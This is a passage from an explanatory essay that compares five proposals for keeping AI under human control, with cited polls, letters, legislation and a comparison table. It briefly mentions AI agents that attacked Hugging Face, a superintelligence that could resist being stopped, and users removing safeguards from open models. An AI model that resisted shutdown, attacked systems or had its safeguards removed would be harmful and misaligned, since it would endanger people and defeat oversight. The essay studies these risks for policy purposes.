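He seems to have been right about demand. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies are trying to make their systems act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense. They add that engineers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

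But Gwern's argument is weaker against Aguirre's proposal than against tools in the strict sense, because Aguirre allows agents that are narrow or weak. The trading program would probably still be legal. Gwern also accepts that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure for them to continue. Aguirre's caps and liability rules are meant to resist that pressure. They could work as long as governments enforce them, but companies and armies would always have a reason to want them relaxed.

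### Prohibition until conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute has also organised a simpler demand. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should last until two things are true:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
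2. Superintelligence also has "strong public buy-in".

Its web page lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. Russell and Wilczek, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking and Tegmark, signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The words "will be done" in the scientific condition mean that scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that whoever builds the system will use it. The public condition is vaguer because it doesn't specify which public has to agree or how large a majority is needed.

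The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the institute, Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The release also quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95 per cent may include people who want light regulation or have no opinion about superintelligence. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

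A prohibition on superintelligence would preserve society's ability to manage without it, and would spare people from having to stop a system that could resist them. But it would do nothing to control weaker systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it would not have prevented that attack.

In return, people would give up very little augmentation, because a superintelligence would do the thinking itself. They would mostly lose or postpone the benefits of replacement, such as a cure that no human researcher could have found, though that loss could be enormous.

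Critics can object that the conditions may be impossible to meet, because scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe without studying one, and the prohibition would stop anyone from building it. Russell replies that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reply is convincing if researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. If they can't, the prohibition would be permanent in practice, and its supporters would have to argue that people should never build a technology whose first test could kill everyone.

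A prohibition also has to bind every country able to build superintelligence, and the statement leaves out how. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to supply part of the answer in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI until there are federal safety rules, and create an agency to oversee the technology. Opponents say that China would then build superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, answers that the Chinese are worried about extinction too. That shared worry is a reason to negotiate, but an American law couldn't ensure that the negotiations succeeded.

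### How the institute changed its position

The Future of Life Institute's older web page favoured supporting safety research over slowing AI down. But in March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies carried on. The institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) supported a pause on experiments with the most advanced AI and a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. The 2025 statement replaced the fixed period with its two conditions.

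Expectations about timing probably explain much of the change. The older page reported that most people worried about superhuman AI thought it was at least decades away, which left time for safety research to catch up. By the time of the press release, the institute claimed that leading experts expected superintelligence within ten years. If less time is left, extra research can achieve less before superintelligence arrives, and delaying its arrival becomes more attractive.

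The institute has also changed its view of where the benefits will come from. The older page suggested that a superintelligence might help people to eradicate war, disease and poverty. The 2024 position is that people can have the vast majority of what they want from AI without one. In July 2026, Tegmark told Democracy Now! in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them", and compared the situation to a zoo, where humans keep other animals in cages. The 2024 position is closer to the 2014 claim that AI would magnify human intelligence. It also makes step 3 of the argument more important, because if people forgo superintelligence, most of the benefit has to come from AI that amplifies them.

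### Pacing

Many people who build AI want to be able to slow it down without prohibiting anything. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

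The signatories wanted government help because no company can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The table gives invented values for two companies, with the first company's result listed first.

| | Second company slows down | Second company races |
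|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first company gets one unit more by racing, whatever the second company does. The same is true for the second company, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A penalty of more than 1 unit for racing would solve the problem if companies were certain to be caught. If inspectors catch only half the companies that race, the penalty has to be more than 2. Pacing therefore needs a way to detect cheats and a way to punish them.

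In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI is starting to help build its successors, and a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. He warned that such agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months.

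His plan starts with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

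Amodei thinks slowing down by even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In the rate-and-time model, if researchers do 100 units of safety work a year and have three years left, two more years would raise the total from 300 units to 500. But they would need to use the time well, and many would have to stop working on making AI more powerful.

Pacing gives people longer to learn how to correct and stop AI systems, but doesn't itself provide that ability. It is less restrictive than the other proposals, because people keep every model they already have and wait only for the next ones, but the wait could still do great harm. If a much more capable AI would have prevented half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a two-year delay would mean 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. That is 0.75 per cent of the world's population, so if we count only people alive now,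 the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who takes Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent seriously should find the delay clearly worthwhile, provided it really helps.

The political response was less encouraging. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. That accusation has some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

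Elon Musk endorsed the call for pacing, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but the companies could go on using their best models to build better ones, and a few executives would have abilities nobody else could match. This is one of the conditions that Davidson and his co-authors fear could lead to a coup.

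On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. An auditor might make broken promises easier to detect, but the only penalty for breaking them is embarrassment. None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

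In November, Amodei returned to the need for law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps his company has taken. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and notes that Amodei regards them as a minimum. Legislation based on them would add the missing penalty if Congress passed it, but it was still a proposal when Zvi wrote on 2 December.

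Zvi also complains that Amodei assumes good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and that Amodei's company is racing towards superintelligence to set an example. Amodei replies that the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful leading company can reduce it. This may be true of present systems, but the argument gives every company a reason to stay in the lead, which is why a voluntary slowdown is so fragile.

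Governments have shown they can delay individual companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials examined its capabilities. These measures affected who could use finished models. Limiting how fast companies develop new models internally would require much closer inspection.

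### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would rather make the world harder to attack than rely on restraining AI companies. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called his proposal "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "differential". Like Bostrom's differential technological development, it would speed up protective technologies, but Buterin also wants them to work without making people depend on a central authority. Better ventilation, which slows the spread of airborne viruses, would meet this condition, but cameras that watched everyone would not, even though they might prevent attacks.

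Some of his examples protect people physically, such as vaccines and power supplies that keep working after a disaster. Others are digital protections, such as software with mathematically proven security and cryptography that lets people prove they are over 18 without giving their names. He also wants to protect public debate, and praises Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X if people who usually disagree with one another find the correction helpful.

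Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its communities govern themselves. In the earlier calculation, strong defences greatly reduced the yearly risk of catastrophe even when a million people could cause one. Buterin hopes to get part of that protection without surveillance.

His proposal mainly preserves society's ability to manage without any particular AI system or supplier. It doesn't make an AI more obedient or easier to switch off. It keeps almost all the benefit of augmentation, since people could use AI to design the vaccines and check the software.

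However, decentralisation and defence can conflict. Giving everyone a powerful model weakens monopolies, but Aguirre points out that users can usually remove a model's safeguards once it is open. So Buterin's principle doesn't settle whether a company should release a model that is equally good at repairing software and breaking into it.

The more serious difficulty is that owners would need many years to improve ventilation in most of the world's buildings, and a superintelligence might arrive sooner. It might also find a form of attack that nobody had prepared for.

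Buterin responded to this worry in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He suggested stronger liability rules and, if these weren't enough, a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if several international bodies approved them every week, and the approval would apply to all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

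This would give defenders more time and fits his distrust of central power better than ordinary licensing. But it needs much the same chips and international agreement as Aguirre's plan. Defensive acceleration alone is therefore a good response to human attackers but a weak one to superintelligence.

### Merging with AI

The last proposal is to change people instead of restraining machines. Erler and Müller summarise Musk's argument that continued progress in AI threatens to make people obsolete unless they greatly augment themselves by merging with it. Musk founded Neuralink to develop brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer. He often complains that people communicate with computers far too slowly, especially when typing.

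Only this one of the five proposals aims at enhancement in the strict sense, since it would change a person's own functioning. People would stay in control by being part of the system. If it worked, their motives would guide the combined mind, and they could judge its conclusions because they had taken part in the thinking.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that a faster connection between brain and computer would help much. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, the plain text of a 100,000-word novel would take about half a second to transmit, but most people take six or seven hours to read it. Most of that time goes to understanding the words, and an implant that delivered them faster wouldn't change that.

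An implant also could not simply load finished understanding into a brain the way one computer copies a file to another, because computers share standard formats, while each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. The implant would have to learn what the patterns in its user's brain mean. Bostrom also points out that people can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body, without surgery.

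These doubts apply most strongly to getting information into the brain. Musk has a better case about getting it out, because people can picture a face in a moment but take an hour to draw a poor likeness. But implants are not yet faster than speech. In a 2023 study, researchers at Stanford used an implant to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

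That result greatly helped someone who could no longer speak clearly, and most human trials have a similar aim. Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024 in Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders and learned to move a cursor by thought. Many of the device's threads slipped out of place within weeks, though the company recovered much of the lost performance with software changes. By January 2026 the company said that 21 people had joined its trials. These trials test whether implants can restore lost abilities, so they are not evidence that implants can make healthy people more intelligent, let alone keep them level with AI.

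Erler and Müller list many risks. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding, scarring and brain damage. Hackers might steal a user's brain data or take over a device the user controls. If an implant also stimulates the brain, they might interfere with what the user experiences. Armies could pressure soldiers to accept implants. If a stray thought sets off a command that causes harm, it may be unclear whether the user is responsible.

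Some of these problems can arise without surgery. Erler and Müller describe headbands, tried in some Chinese schools, that claim to measure pupils' attention. An employer who required a similar device might threaten workers' privacy and their freedom to let their minds wander, even if the readings were accurate. People who couldn't afford a useful device, or whose brain activity was harder to read, would fall behind.

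Regulators can reduce many of these risks by certifying devices and surgeons and by requiring good security. But Gwern's argument about speed applies to implants too. If a merged person's brain still does a tenth of the work at its old pace, the combined mind can't become more than ten times faster, however good the machine is. A machine working alone wouldn't have this limit.

A supporter of merging could fairly answer that the merged person needn't outpace fully independent AI if other people restrict it. But then the restrictions protect people, and the implant only adds to what they can do. Merging also requires decades of medical research, or at least much better devices than those of 2026, so it can't replace the other proposals in the meantime.

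### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | How it works | Control it mainly protects | Benefit given up | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Caps on computation, strict liability and licences keep autonomy, generality and intelligence apart | People can correct or stop AI | Whatever needs AGI, including faster cures | Agents are faster and more useful, so they will displace tools | Rules can make dangerous agents unprofitable or illegal while governments enforce them |
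| Prohibition | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Society can manage without superintelligence | Little augmentation, but possibly great benefits from replacement | Nobody may ever be able to meet the conditions | Researchers can learn from weaker systems, and developers should have to prove safety |
| Pacing | Evaluators inside companies and agreed limits on progress | More time to learn how to correct and stop AI | A delay, perhaps of a year or two | Companies and countries that slow down may lose to those that don't | Inspection and legal penalties can make slowing down the better choice |
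| Defensive acceleration | Faster development of technologies that protect people without centralising power | Society can manage without any one AI or supplier | Almost none | Defences may come too late or fail against superintelligence | A temporary worldwide cut in computing power could buy time |
| Merging | Implants connect people's brains to AI | Users keep their own judgement | None in principle, but a long wait | A faster connection doesn't speed up understanding, and the brain remains the slowest part | Implants may help people to express ideas, and needn't outpace AI if other rules restrain it |
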